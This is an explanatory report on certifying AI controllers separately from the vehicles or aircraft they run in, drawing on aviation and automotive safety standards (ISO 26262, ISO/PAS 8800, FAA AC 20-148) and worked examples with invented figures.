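# Certifying an AI controller separately from the body and setting it will run in

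## Controller, body and setting: what a separate certificate would claim

An AI controller is a software module that decides what a machine does next. It takes in sensor readings and a goal, and outputs commands such as a steering angle, a rotor speed or an hourly drug dose. Engineers once wrote these modules rule by rule, but many newer ones are trained on data. Cars, aircraft, robots and medical pumps can all run on them, and a supplier with a good one will want to sell it for more than one machine.

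Safety certification is the procedure by which an authority or assessor accepts, on evidence, that putting a system into use does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. In transport, it mostly applies to whole machines. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft or engines. The first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also apply to whole vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a shared method for validating vehicles equipped with a driving system, and the entry in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, concerns the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". By contrast, a certificate for the controller alone would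 cover a module that a manufacturer could later install in a machine the assessor had never seen.

### One module, two vehicles

Suppose a company trains one driving module and sells it to two manufacturers, one building a small electric delivery van and the other a city bus. The module is the controller. The body is the machine it drives: the sensors, the steering and brake actuators, the on-board computer, the mass, and the way all of this responds to a command. Each vehicle also has its own software, such as anti-lock braking. The module plugs into the host, which is the body and this existing software together. The setting is everything the vehicle meets in use, including its tasks and the people around it. The van stops on residential streets, while the bus pulls in beside crowded kerbs with passengers standing in the aisle. A braking command that only jolts a parcel in the van can throw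 a bus passenger to the floor.

The controller, body and setting form a closed loop. In a vehicle, for example, the controller commands the brakes, the vehicle slows, the cameras pick up a changed scene, and the next command depends on that scene. Replaying recorded video to the controller leaves out this feedback, because its commands can't change the recording.

Each manufacturer here is an integrator, the organisation that puts the controller into a particular body and is responsible for the combination. An integrator needs an operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. The integrator also needs a safety case, which is a structured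 argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the draft UN rules, the manufacturer uses the safety case to show that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley.

The supplier of the module cannot write either document in full, because the vehicle and the bus route may still be undecided when the module ships. But the supplier can write down what it assumes, for example that the brakes respond within a fifth of a second. Such a statement is an assumption of use, and the integrator has to check it. An ODD alone is not enough, because the one in the freeway example specifies the road and the weather but not how quickly the brakes respond.

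### Working as specified, and not going badly wrong

Much of the disagreement over separate certificates comes from confusing verification with certification. According to *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001), verification shows that something works correctly, while certification must also show that it cannot go badly wrong, even when other things are going wrong. Verifying the driving module might mean showing that it stops for a pedestrian within the specified distance when the cameras are clean and the brakes are sound. Certifying the van also means asking what happens when mud covers a camera, one brake circuit loses pressure, or the computer restarts while the van is moving fast.

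A module that goes silent has lost its function, and the host's designers can often plan for this. A module that sends the wrong command has malfunctioned, and Rushby notes that in aircraft safety analysis, malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of function. How serious a malfunction is depends on the machine and its setting. The same false steering command has different consequences in a van at walking pace and in a loaded bus on a bridge, so an assessor who has only the module cannot rank its failures by the harm they would do.

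A further limit of verification is that it compares a product with its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. This matters more for a component sold into many machines than for one built for a single machine. In aviation, engineers analyse the aircraft for safety down to a certain level of detail. Below that level, which is where software falls, they write requirements for each component and demand that the component meet them. Rushby gives the example of a fuel management system. The software is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks as its requirements specify, but its safety depends on how the pumping affects the aircraft's balance, the loads on its structure and the supply of fuel to the engines. He reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. That finding concerns conventional software in a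 careful industry, and it draws on incident reports and anecdote because the companies do not publish their internal data. Still, it bears directly on a separately supplied controller, which is weakest in its requirements. Requirements written for one arrangement of tanks can be wrong for another, and software that meets them perfectly will then do the wrong thing.

### What the supplier might be claiming

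A certificate for the module alone could carry any of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

The strongest claim a separate certificate could make is that the controller is safe in any body and setting. If integrators could rely on that claim, they would have nothing left to check.

A weaker, conditional claim is that the controller behaves in a stated way wherever a list of stated assumptions is true. The integrator has to check those assumptions for a given van before relying on the claim. If the list is short and each item is easy to measure, this is still far less work than starting again.

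The weakest claim a separate certificate could make is that some of the tests, reviews and analyses an authority accepted in one project can count again in the next. This claim doesn't promise safety. Aviation already allows such reuse for certain software. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 20-148, a supplier can carry approval evidence for reusable items such as operating systems and libraries from one aircraft project to another, but Rushby stresses that there is no provision for certifying any software in isolation. The integrator repeats less work but still has to make the whole argument for the finished aircraft.

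Of these, the unconditional claim can be ruled out at once. It fails for a controller that consists of a single line of arithmetic.

### A controller that is stable in one body and unstable in the next

Take a machine with one quantity to keep at zero, say the van's sideways distance x from the middle of its lane. The body obeys a simple law:

x′ = b·u

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, u is the command, and b is the strength of the actuator, meaning how much movement a given command produces. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error:

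u = −K·x

The constant K, called the gain, sets how hard it pushes. Cameras, image processing and the vehicle's network all take time, so the controller acts on the value that x had τ seconds ago. Putting the two laws together gives the behaviour of the closed loop:

x′(t) = −b·K·x(t − τ)

In this equation, x decays to zero exactly when the product b·K·τ is between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57), according to Berezansky and Braverman's *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a non-delay term* (2016). *An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024) gives the same range and adds that the equation is unstable outside it.

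The number π/2 comes from the border between stability and instability. There the van swings from side to side forever by the same distance, so x follows a curve such as cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the oscillation. Its rate of change is −ω·sin(ωt), which under the equation must equal −b·K·cos(ωt − ωτ). The two match for all t when ω = b·K and ωτ = π/2, so b·K·τ = π/2. The correction is then a quarter of a cycle late, so the hardest push arrives just as the van crosses the middle of the lane and carries it equally far to the other side.

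Now fix the gain at K = 10 per second and install the same controller in three hosts.

| Host | b | τ (seconds) | b·K·τ | What happens to the swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | Stable: each full cycle is about 22% the size of the last |
| Slower sensing | 1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | Unstable: the swings nearly double with each cycle |
| Stronger actuator | 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | Unstable: the same growth, at twice the pace |

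The code is identical in every row, and no component has broken. In the last row, the only difference is an actuator that would be sold as an improvement. Even if a supplier had tested the controller honestly and at length in the original host, the results would have been correct there but would not have carried over to the other two hosts.

The same arithmetic also gives a workable conditional claim. With K = 10, the loop is stable in any host where b·τ is below 0.157 seconds. The supplier can print that inequality on a data sheet without knowing who will buy the module, and an integrator can measure b and τ in an afternoon to check whether its vehicle qualifies.

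The law x′ = b·u is itself an assumption about the body. Suppose the body also has damping, a force that always draws x back towards zero. Berezansky and Braverman note that if the damping is constant, a loop that was stable without it stays stable. They also show that intermittent damping can destroy stability. In their example, the controller reads x once per second and holds its command until the next reading. With b·K equal to 1.8, at each reading x has crossed zero and is 0.8 times its previous size, so the swings shrink. Then they add damping that acts only during roughly the first quarter of each second. It helps bring x to zero early, but the held command, computed from the old reading, keeps pushing for the rest of the second. At the next reading, x is 1.34 times its previous size, and the swings grow. An integrator who checked only actuator strength and timing would have passed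 this host.

All of this is harder with a learned controller, because a neural network has no single K to put into an inequality. The National Academies warn that controllers trained by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) can be highly effective on complex machines but can still behave unstably and cause crashes.

### Hazards that no interface shows

An engineer would know to look for actuator strength and delay at the connection between controller and body, but Rushby's 2001 argument concerns hazards in less obvious places. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a Californian research institute, made the argument in a NASA-funded study. He was sympathetic to the aim of separate certification. If authorities could certify components separately, a supplier would develop the argument for its component once, and an aircraft manufacturer choosing among several suppliers would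 need only a new integration argument for each.

Traditional certification treats a component and the rest of the aircraft as one indivisible whole. Modular certification would establish properties of each separately and then combine them. Rushby argues that this is difficult because designers define interfaces for normal operation, while certification is largely about abnormal operation, and a failing component can harm the rest of the aircraft by a route that no interface describes.

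Rushby's example is the tyres on Concorde, one of which had crashed outside Paris the year before. The tyres' normal interfaces with the aircraft are mechanical, through the wheels and the runway, and thermal, through the heat that hot tyres give off once the undercarriage has folded away after take-off. These interfaces suggest sensible requirements: the tyres must be strong and durable, shed water, and bear the aircraft's weight over a take-off run of a given length and speed. None of these requirements concerns fuel, yet a disintegrating tyre can penetrate the tanks in the wing. The hazard might not exist on another aircraft, but the only way to find out is to examine the tyres on that aircraft, as traditional certification does. Rushby concludes that modular certification, "construed in its most general form, is infeasible".

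Rushby then considers a narrower version, in which X is only the software for one function, such as the thrust reversers that slow an aircraft after landing. He finds this "completely unworkable", because control software cannot be certified separately from the function it controls. In his example, a command to deploy the reversers is routine on the runway but potentially catastrophic in the air, and the software alone doesn't determine which. The same problem applies to an AI controller sold without a body. Rushby goes on to set out conditions under which software components could be certified using only assumptions about one another, but even then the aircraft is known.

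Concorde's tyres show that the usual list of interfaces was incomplete, but not that every list must be. Once engineers know about the hazard, they can turn it into a condition, for instance that the tank skin must withstand a tyre fragment of a certain mass and speed, and a tyre supplier can add that condition to its data sheet. A list still omits hazards that nobody has thought of. The FAA refuses to certify parts in isolation because of experience with such hazards, which often arise from unanticipated interactions among supposedly separate systems. In one incident Rushby cites, false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched led the slats, the surfaces on the front of the wing that add lift, to retract during take-off. Examining the complete aircraft protects against unknown interactions better than a list does, though not completely, since Rushby adds that the interactions may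 be too complex for the examiners as well.

### Safety as a property of the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that "safety is a system property, not a component property", in a passage that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes. In her view safety is emergent, meaning that it arises from the way parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting them one at a time. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, writes that "safety depends on context, while reliability does not", and gives the example of a gun. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointing away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe, but the same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable and not safe at all.

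Leveson has been more specific about software. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2013) writes that the safety of software depends on its logic, the behaviour of the hardware that runs it, the state of the system it controls, and the state of the environment. In the lane-keeping example, the gain K is part of the logic, part of the delay τ comes from the hardware, and the strength b is a property of the vehicle. Ice on the road is part of the environment and changes how far the vehicle moves for a given command. Leveson argues that a change in any of these invalidates all previous experience with the software. Her example is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, whose record became irrelevant when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

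Leveson allows past experience to count after a change only if "one can prove that the change will not lead to an accident", and the proof cannot be statistical. A defender of conditional certificates can use this exception. The supplier of the lane-keeping controller need not call it safe. The supplier asserts only that the loop will be stable wherever b·τ stays below 0.157 seconds and the body obeys the assumed law. An integrator later judges whether a particular van is safe, after establishing that the conditions hold there and examining the rest of the vehicle. On this account, safety remains a property of the whole system, and the certificate supplies one premise of the argument for it. Leveson's principle therefore rules out the unconditional claim but not the conditional one, provided that people can state the conditions and check them.

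The main disagreement is over that proviso. Leveson writes that analysing a system part by part assumes that taking it apart does not distort the property of interest, and that the interactions among the parts are completely known and relatively simple. She thinks these assumptions seldom hold for tightly coupled, highly automated systems. They hold for x′ = b·u, but a change as small as the intermittent damping makes them fail.

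Checking assumptions is a separate difficulty, and for learned controllers some assumptions cannot be checked in time. An integrator can measure a delay on a test bench, but cannot measure in advance whether the supplier's training data varied in all the ways the streets will. The National Academies find that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions of this second kind, "which cannot be checked prior to deployment", particularly where the component must recognise that it has met something new or has left the conditions it was built for. Adding a detector that makes the machine refuse to operate outside its ODD does not remove the problem, because the detector may itself depend on learned perception and make errors.

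Somebody has to monitor conditions like these for as long as the machine is in service. Leveson describes this as a normal part of safety engineering, because somebody must confirm in operation that the assumptions made during analysis, design and certification still hold. According to Sidley, the draft UN driving rules similarly required manufacturers to have processes to monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. For the module in the van and the bus, the supplier's certificate would depend partly on what two other companies notice on the road and whether they tell the supplier.

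## Cars: components certified against an assumed vehicle

Carmakers buy many safety-related parts from suppliers that sell the same part to several customers, so conditional claims have become routine in the car industry. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker checks those assumptions against the real one. The procedure comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A part developed this way is called a safety element out of context (SEooC). Clause 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) covers the idea, with examples of a whole system, a hardware component and a software component.

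Neither the clause nor the standard is law. Part 10 has "an informative character only", according to its first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), and the other parts prevail wherever they differ from it. Vehicle approval doesn't depend on ISO 26262, but most contracts with electronics suppliers call for it, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. The guideline's typical examples of an SEooC are microcontrollers and general-purpose communication software. Their surroundings are much easier to describe than those of a driving module.

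### How a supplier designs for an unknown car

In ordinary development, engineers derive safety requirements from the vehicle. In ISO's airbag example, they begin with the hazard that the airbag inflates when there has been no crash. They turn this into a safety goal that the airbag must not deploy unless a crash requires it. To meet the goal, they decide on redundant collision detection. The resulting design has two independent accelerometers facing in different directions and two independent firing circuits, and the airbag inflates only if both circuits close.

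Each safety goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development must be. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, the likelihood of being in the dangerous situation from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of controlling the event from 1 to 3. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a level, which amounts to adding them up. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM ("quality management"), which means that ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures.

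These ratings describe a vehicle and its use. Suppose a false braking command could cause life-threatening injuries (3) in a situation the vehicle meets often (4), and a driver could normally control the result (2). The total is 9, which is ASIL C. If the same module is used in a vehicle with no driver to step in, the last rating rises to 3 and the total to 10, which is ASIL D.

A supplier without a vehicle has to start partway down this chain and assume the results of the earlier steps. For the driving module, it might assume automatic braking in town for a light commercial vehicle. It then assumes the hazards, the safety goals and an ASIL for each. From these it derives requirements for the module, builds it, and verifies it with the rigour required for that ASIL. It also writes a safety case, but only for the requirements it has assumed.

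The supplier then writes out its assumptions of use in a safety manual, along with instructions for integrating, configuring and testing the part. *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by the testing and certification company Intertek, lists the usual kinds of assumption: the allocation of ASILs, timing constraints, diagnostic budgets and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. Intertek describes validation as showing that the element meets its safety requirements "under the assumed context". The results apply to a buyer's vehicle only to the extent that it resembles the assumed one.

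The integrator carries out its own hazard analysis, derives its own requirements, and checks whether the supplier's assumed requirements match them. It also checks each assumption of use. The chipmaker Microchip states in the definitions for its safety manual that the system integrator "shall" verify and fulfil all of these assumptions. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook the effort involved.

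If the actual vehicle does not match the assumed one, ZVEI says the integrator can either treat the element as unsuitable or add safety measures to make up the difference. In practice, the supplier may also change the component, or the carmaker may change the vehicle. Under ISO 26262's change-management process, engineers first carry out an impact analysis to find out which requirements, tests and parts of the safety case the change would affect.

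The wording of the assumptions is the weak point. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012), a paper from Audi, the chipmaker Infineon and others, found an "inherent ambiguity" in requirements that rest on assumptions, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. The paper was about a software driver for electric motors, of the kind used in power steering. Researchers have since tried to reduce this ambiguity by writing assumptions and guarantees as formal contracts.

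### Five assumptions, checked against a van and a bus

Suppose the supplier of the driving module lists the following five assumptions in its safety manual, and the makers of the delivery van and the city bus each check their own vehicle against them. The figures are invented, but they are of a kind an engineer would recognise.

| Assumption of use | Limit in the manual | Delivery van | City bus |
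|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from camera image to braking force | At most 300 ms | 220 ms | 280 ms |
| Camera height above the road | 1.4 to 1.8 m | 1.6 m | **2.4 m: fails** |
| Braking the module can command | At least 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | **4 m/s²: fails** |
| Diagnostics: host reports a frozen camera image | Within 100 ms | 60 ms | 90 ms |
| ODD | Town streets, daylight, up to 50 km/h | Within it | Within it |

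The van passes every row, but the bus fails two because its camera sits high behind a tall windscreen and its maker has capped automatic braking to protect standing passengers.

Camera height matters if the module estimates distance from how far below the horizon a pedestrian's feet appear. On a flat road, that angle depends on the camera's height divided by the distance. If the camera is mounted at 2.4 m but the module is designed for one at 1.6 m, the module will place everything a third too close, so a pedestrian 30 m away will appear to be 20 m away.

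The module uses the braking row to calculate when to start an emergency stop. At 50 km/h it calculates a stopping distance of about 20 m, made up of 4 m during the delay and 16 m of braking at 6 m/s². The bus, which can brake at only 4 m/s², needs about 28 m.

On a test track, the bus would still stop in time because the two errors cancel out. The module brakes when the pedestrian seems to be 20 m away but is really 30 m away, and the bus stops with about 2 m to spare. If an engineer then enters the correct camera height, the module will wait until the pedestrian really is 20 m away, and the bus will hit them at about 28 km/h. Engineers therefore need to check the rows even if the combination passes a test, and a repair to one row needs an impact analysis that covers the others.

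The supplier could change the module to expect braking of 4 m/s², but the module would then have to recognise pedestrians reliably at 28 m instead of 20 m, and the supplier would have to repeat its perception tests at the longer distance. If the bus maker raises the braking cap to 6 m/s², the braking row passes, but passengers in the aisle may fall, a hazard that did not exist in the light commercial vehicle the supplier had assumed. The bus maker could also mount the camera lower, which would resolve the camera-height row but not the braking row.

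### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

All five rows would make sense for a hand-written module. A learned module brings a further difficulty, because it can fail to see a pedestrian even when every component is working as designed. ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, according to its scope. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

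ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, tailors and extends both standards for AI. It is a publicly available specification, one step short of a full international standard. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles and focuses on machine learning.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) ties each AI element closely to its "encompassing system", the larger vehicle system around the element. The introduction places hazard analysis outside the document's scope and leaves it to engineers working on the whole vehicle. They send safety requirements to the AI team, which reports back the cases where the element doesn't meet its requirements or meets them for only part of the range of inputs. At the end, validation has to confirm that the element meets its allocated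 requirements once it is inside the encompassing system.

A company selling a module for unknown vehicles has no vehicle team to supply requirements or to receive a list of the module's known weaknesses. It can partly make up for this with ISO 26262's method for a safety element out of context (SEooC), by assuming the requirements and documenting the weaknesses in the safety manual. The final validation still needs a vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause or annex devoted to elements developed out of context, and its aim is a "project-specific assurance argument". That aim doesn't prevent a supplier from using the SEooC method, but the resulting argument would be about an assumed project.

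Even when the vehicle is real, the requirements for its AI component may be missing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and other measurable targets for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in limited conditions but may ask a human to take over. If carmakers have trouble deriving such numbers for their own vehicles, a supplier's assumed numbers deserve particular suspicion.

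Learning also changes the form of requirements. ZVEI explains that conventional software "does not fail with a certain probability"; a fault either violates a safety requirement or does not. Requirements for a learned component are often rates, such as the share of images in which it finds a pedestrian. These rates depend on the mix of conditions. If the module finds nearly every pedestrian in clear weather but far fewer in fog, its overall rate will be lower in a foggy town than in a dry one, even when both are inside the ODD. The safety manual would need to give either the mix of conditions behind each rate or a separate rate for each condition.

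Unused functions are another difficulty. A component made for many buyers usually does more than any one of them needs, and ISO 26262 accepts this if the integrator can keep the extra functions switched off. ZVEI suggests monitoring which parts of the program run, or having the compiler remove code that nothing calls. Neither helps much with a neural network that has learned motorway and town driving together, since it may have no separate code for each. The integrator can prevent the motorway behaviour only by not engaging the module on motorways.

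UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, starts from the whole system. The system's developer must present a safety case, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes one that encompasses "the vehicle, infrastructure, and processes". The standard covers the validation of machine-learning functions, and UL notes that it permits but does not require conformity with ISO 26262. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, a principal contributor to the standard calls it an umbrella under which other standards fit. A supplier's SEooC documents could therefore be evidence within a UL 4600 safety case, but someone must still argue that the vehicle as a whole is safe. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the developer, must check that case.

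### A stop-sign detector and the vehicle behind its numbers

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), from BSI, the British standards body, follows a road-sign detector through the steps of ISO/PAS 8800. The example is an illustration rather than a report on a product, but it shows how much detail about the vehicle goes into the requirements for one learned component.

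Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may safely miss in 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing that number by the number of signs it is likely to pass gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. But the detector sees each sign in many video frames, so the vehicle's architect must decide in how many of them it must recognise the sign for the vehicle to respond safely, which depends on the frame rate and the decision-making software. The distance at which detection must begin depends on the vehicle's top speed and its worst braking on a bad road. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames when one is within 80 metres.

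Every part of that sentence would be an assumption of use if the detector were sold separately. A vehicle that brakes half as hard needs nearly twice the distance to stop, so 80 metres would be too short. A different frame rate or decision rule would change the 95%.

Hawkins then translates the vehicle's requirements into a score that developers can use in training. The detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, which combines how many signs it finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. It must also keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to signs. This partly solves the problem of mixed conditions, because good results in sunshine can't make up for poor ones in fog. In testing, the chosen model kept the required score until artificial haze, which Hawkins treats as a stand-in for fog, reached a level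 of 0.5. An integrator would still have to work out what density of fog on its own roads matches that level.

The example includes two transfers between bodies. The roughly 52,000 training images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera from the one on the British target vehicle. The developers remove signs not used in Britain and accept the remaining images because the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. Under a footnote to the requirement, the images should also reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle. The reported check doesn't include mounting position, which caused the bus to fail in the invented table.

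The other transfer concerns the neural network. The developers start from the weights, or learned numerical settings, of a network used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles meet sufficiently similar scenes. They retrain the network and test it against the new vehicle's requirements, using verification images prepared by people outside the development team. Reusing the weights saves computing time, but none of the truck's safety evidence counts towards the new vehicle.

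### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that a QM rating, which a supplier might seek in order to avoid much of this work, is a poor guide for AI. A component with no ASIL can still cause a hazard, because the ASIL analysis considers malfunctions but not insufficient performance.

One example is hands-off driving, a feature that steers the car on motorways while the driver keeps watching the road. Perception software uses cameras, radar and satellite positioning to decide whether the car is on a road where the feature may operate. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, and the software misidentifies the road as the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

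In the malfunction analysis, the team rated severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each. The total is 6, so the function is rated QM. The team recorded no safe state because the driver is responsible for activating the feature in the right place. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings require a further assessment of the remaining risk, which the team assumed was too high for the sake of the example. The case therefore shows that a function rated QM can still be hazardous, but not how often this happens in real cars.

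The argument is stronger for a component that will go into several vehicles, because the QM rating depends on the vehicle. For a vehicle that drives beside a motorway every day, exposure rises from 2 to 4 and the total becomes 8, which is ASIL B. For one that also lacks an attentive driver, the total is 9, or ASIL C. A supplier that developed the perception software under ordinary quality management would have done too little for either vehicle.

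Abbaspour and colleagues derive sample requirements for the software, with precise numbers that an integrator could easily misinterpret. Under one requirement, at least 99% of the software's decisions about the road must be correct, with no more than one false decision in ten hours. Under another, the software must produce a confidence score at least five times a second, which amounts to 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counted as a decision, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the other limit would allow one. The figures can be reconciled only if the developers count decisions in some other way, which they would have to specify in the safety manual.

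The same requirements rely on the host vehicle. When the confidence score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds by alerting the driver and slowing the car under control, which assumes there is a driver. The paper also gives a sample risk target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false decision in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so meeting the target would require that no more than one in a thousand false decisions lead to such an event. The driver, the road and the vehicle's other systems have to keep the rest from doing so, and the supplier provides none of these.

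### What the certificates cover

Certificates to ISO/PAS 8800 now exist, but most of the public ones cover a company's processes. In August 2026, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first, which covers the management processes of the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a state-owned Chinese carmaker. A year earlier, another assessor, SGS-TÜV Saar, had awarded Geely Auto what it called the world's first certificate for compliance of AI safety processes (SGS, *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification*, 2025).

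Process certificates still apply when the body changes, because a company's way of managing data or reviewing tests doesn't depend on which vehicle it is building for. For the same reason, an integrator can learn little from them about a particular module. A carmaker could reasonably prefer a supplier that has one, but it would still need to check the camera height.

A certificate for a product followed in March 2026, when the chip-design company Synopsys announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified its MACsec block (Suriyanarayanan, 2026, *World First*). The block is a ready-made piece of chip design that protects data on a vehicle's internal network from tampering. Its package includes an AI safety manual and an AI safety assurance argument, much as an SEooC's would. The block has a place in the safety argument because it carries sensor data that AI systems use, and late or altered data could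 cause a wrong braking decision. But it does not recognise pedestrians or choose a steering angle, which are far harder jobs to specify than its own. There appears to be no published certificate for a learned driving module.

NVIDIA, which sells computers and driving software to carmakers, has gone furthest in organising checks on the integrator's side. Its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab examines how partners have integrated their products with NVIDIA's safety elements. ANAB, an American accreditation board, accredited the lab on 2 January 2025, according to its *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), and reported that June that it had extended the scope to industrial, robotic and agricultural technologies (ANAB, 2025). ANSI's June 2026 announcement, *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), describes the lab as the first inspection programme for the safety of physical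 AI systems that ANAB has accredited.

The inspectors review documents. For hardware, they compare a partner's documents with NVIDIA's safety manuals and with a set of requirements for integrators of its SEooC platform. They can also review AI functions against ISO/PAS 8800. This resembles the integrator's check in the van and bus table, but the supplier does it. NVIDIA knows what it assumed, so it can spot a partner that has misread the manual.

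The lab is less independent than the phrase "advancing independent assurance" in the June announcement might suggest. ANAB did independently verify the lab's competence and impartiality, but the certificate classes it as a "Type C (second party) body" under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, which reserves Type A for bodies independent of the parties involved. A Type C body may belong to a company that designs or supplies the kind of item it inspects, provided that it keeps inspection separate from that other work.

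NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* says the lab's reports support final certification by an outside agency, which "remains a separate assessment". A favourable report is evidence that a carmaker has followed NVIDIA's manual. The outside agency and the carmaker's own engineers still have to judge whether the manual's assumptions about the vehicle are correct.

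## Aircraft: reusable software and acceptance letters

In the car industry, the two companies involved mostly check a supplier's assumptions between themselves, but in aviation a public authority also examines the evidence and can state in writing how much of it is accepted. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), also known as Advisory Circular 20-148, sets out the procedure for software. A reusable software component (RSC) is a piece of software together with the documents that serve as evidence for it. The FAA's examples are software libraries, operating systems and communication protocols. The definition also allows "specific system software functions", so it doesn't exclude a controller. But none of the examples decides where the aircraft goes, and an operating system does much the same job in every aircraft.

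Before 2004, a supplier selling the same software for a second aircraft had to either resubmit its documents and repeat the work, or trace them back through an earlier approval and justify why they were still valid. No procedure let accepted evidence pass directly from one company's project to another's until the circular created one. Following the circular is voluntary, and it applies only if the developer, the integrator, the authority and the applicant all agree that the component is reusable. The applicant is the manufacturer seeking approval, and is sometimes also the integrator. The FAA warns that the first applicant will probably spend more than it would have on ordinary software.

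### Full, partial or no credit

The evidence follows DO-178B, an industry standard for airborne software that DO-178C has since succeeded. DO-178B consists largely of objectives, things a developer must show, for instance that the source code follows a coding standard. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

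For each objective, the developer claims full, partial or no credit and lists its assumptions, the supporting documents, and the work that remains for the integrator or applicant.

For the integrator to get full credit for an objective, the developer's documents must satisfy it completely, and somebody must show that the assumptions hold in the new aircraft. If the integrator has to do anything more, the credit is only partial, even if the developer has specified exactly what to do. If an assumption fails, the integrator gets no credit for that objective. The FAA gives the example of a developer that assumes the source code, compiler and compiler settings will stay the same.

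An RSC is unlikely to satisfy every objective, according to the FAA, and some kinds of evidence typically have to come from the integrator:

- Timing and memory use depend on the aircraft's processor and on the other programs running on it.
- Data coupling and control coupling are the ways in which programs affect one another, by exchanging data or by influencing when another program runs. They can't be analysed until the other programs are known.
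- Hardware-software integration tests need the actual computer.
- Robustness tests feed the software abnormal inputs. The developer runs some of these, but the integrator has to repeat them on the integrated system.
- Installation tests include bench tests, ground tests, flight tests and test pilots' evaluations of effects on the flight deck.

The developer probably also cannot show that the component's requirements agree with those of the aircraft system, or that the developer's own design decisions leave the system safe. This gap is manageable for an operating system, but it is most of the problem for a controller, since Rushby traced essentially all known failures of flight software to improper requirements.

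### Three rows for a learned landing module

Suppose a supplier trains a neural network to fly the final approach and landing of small cargo aircraft with no pilot on board. The supplier fixes the network's weights before sale and offers the module to several manufacturers. Three rows of the module's credit table might look like this. The entries are invented, and the objectives paraphrase DO-178B.

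| Objective | Credit | Assumptions | Evidence supplied | Left for the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code follows the coding standard | Full | Nobody alters the source code | Code review records | Nothing further |
| Compiled program is compatible with the aircraft's computer | Partial | Same processor, compiler and compiler settings | Timing and memory measurements on the supplier's test computer | Repeat the measurements with the aircraft's other software running |
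| Software requirements comply with the system's requirements | None | Approach speed, mass and control response lie within stated ranges | The module's own requirements | Assess the aircraft's hazards, write the system requirements and compare the module's with them |

The first row gets full credit because it covers only the code that multiplies and adds the network's numbers. The same code could run a network that lands the aircraft safely or one that crashes it, so a supplier could receive full credit on many such rows while showing very little about how well the network lands.

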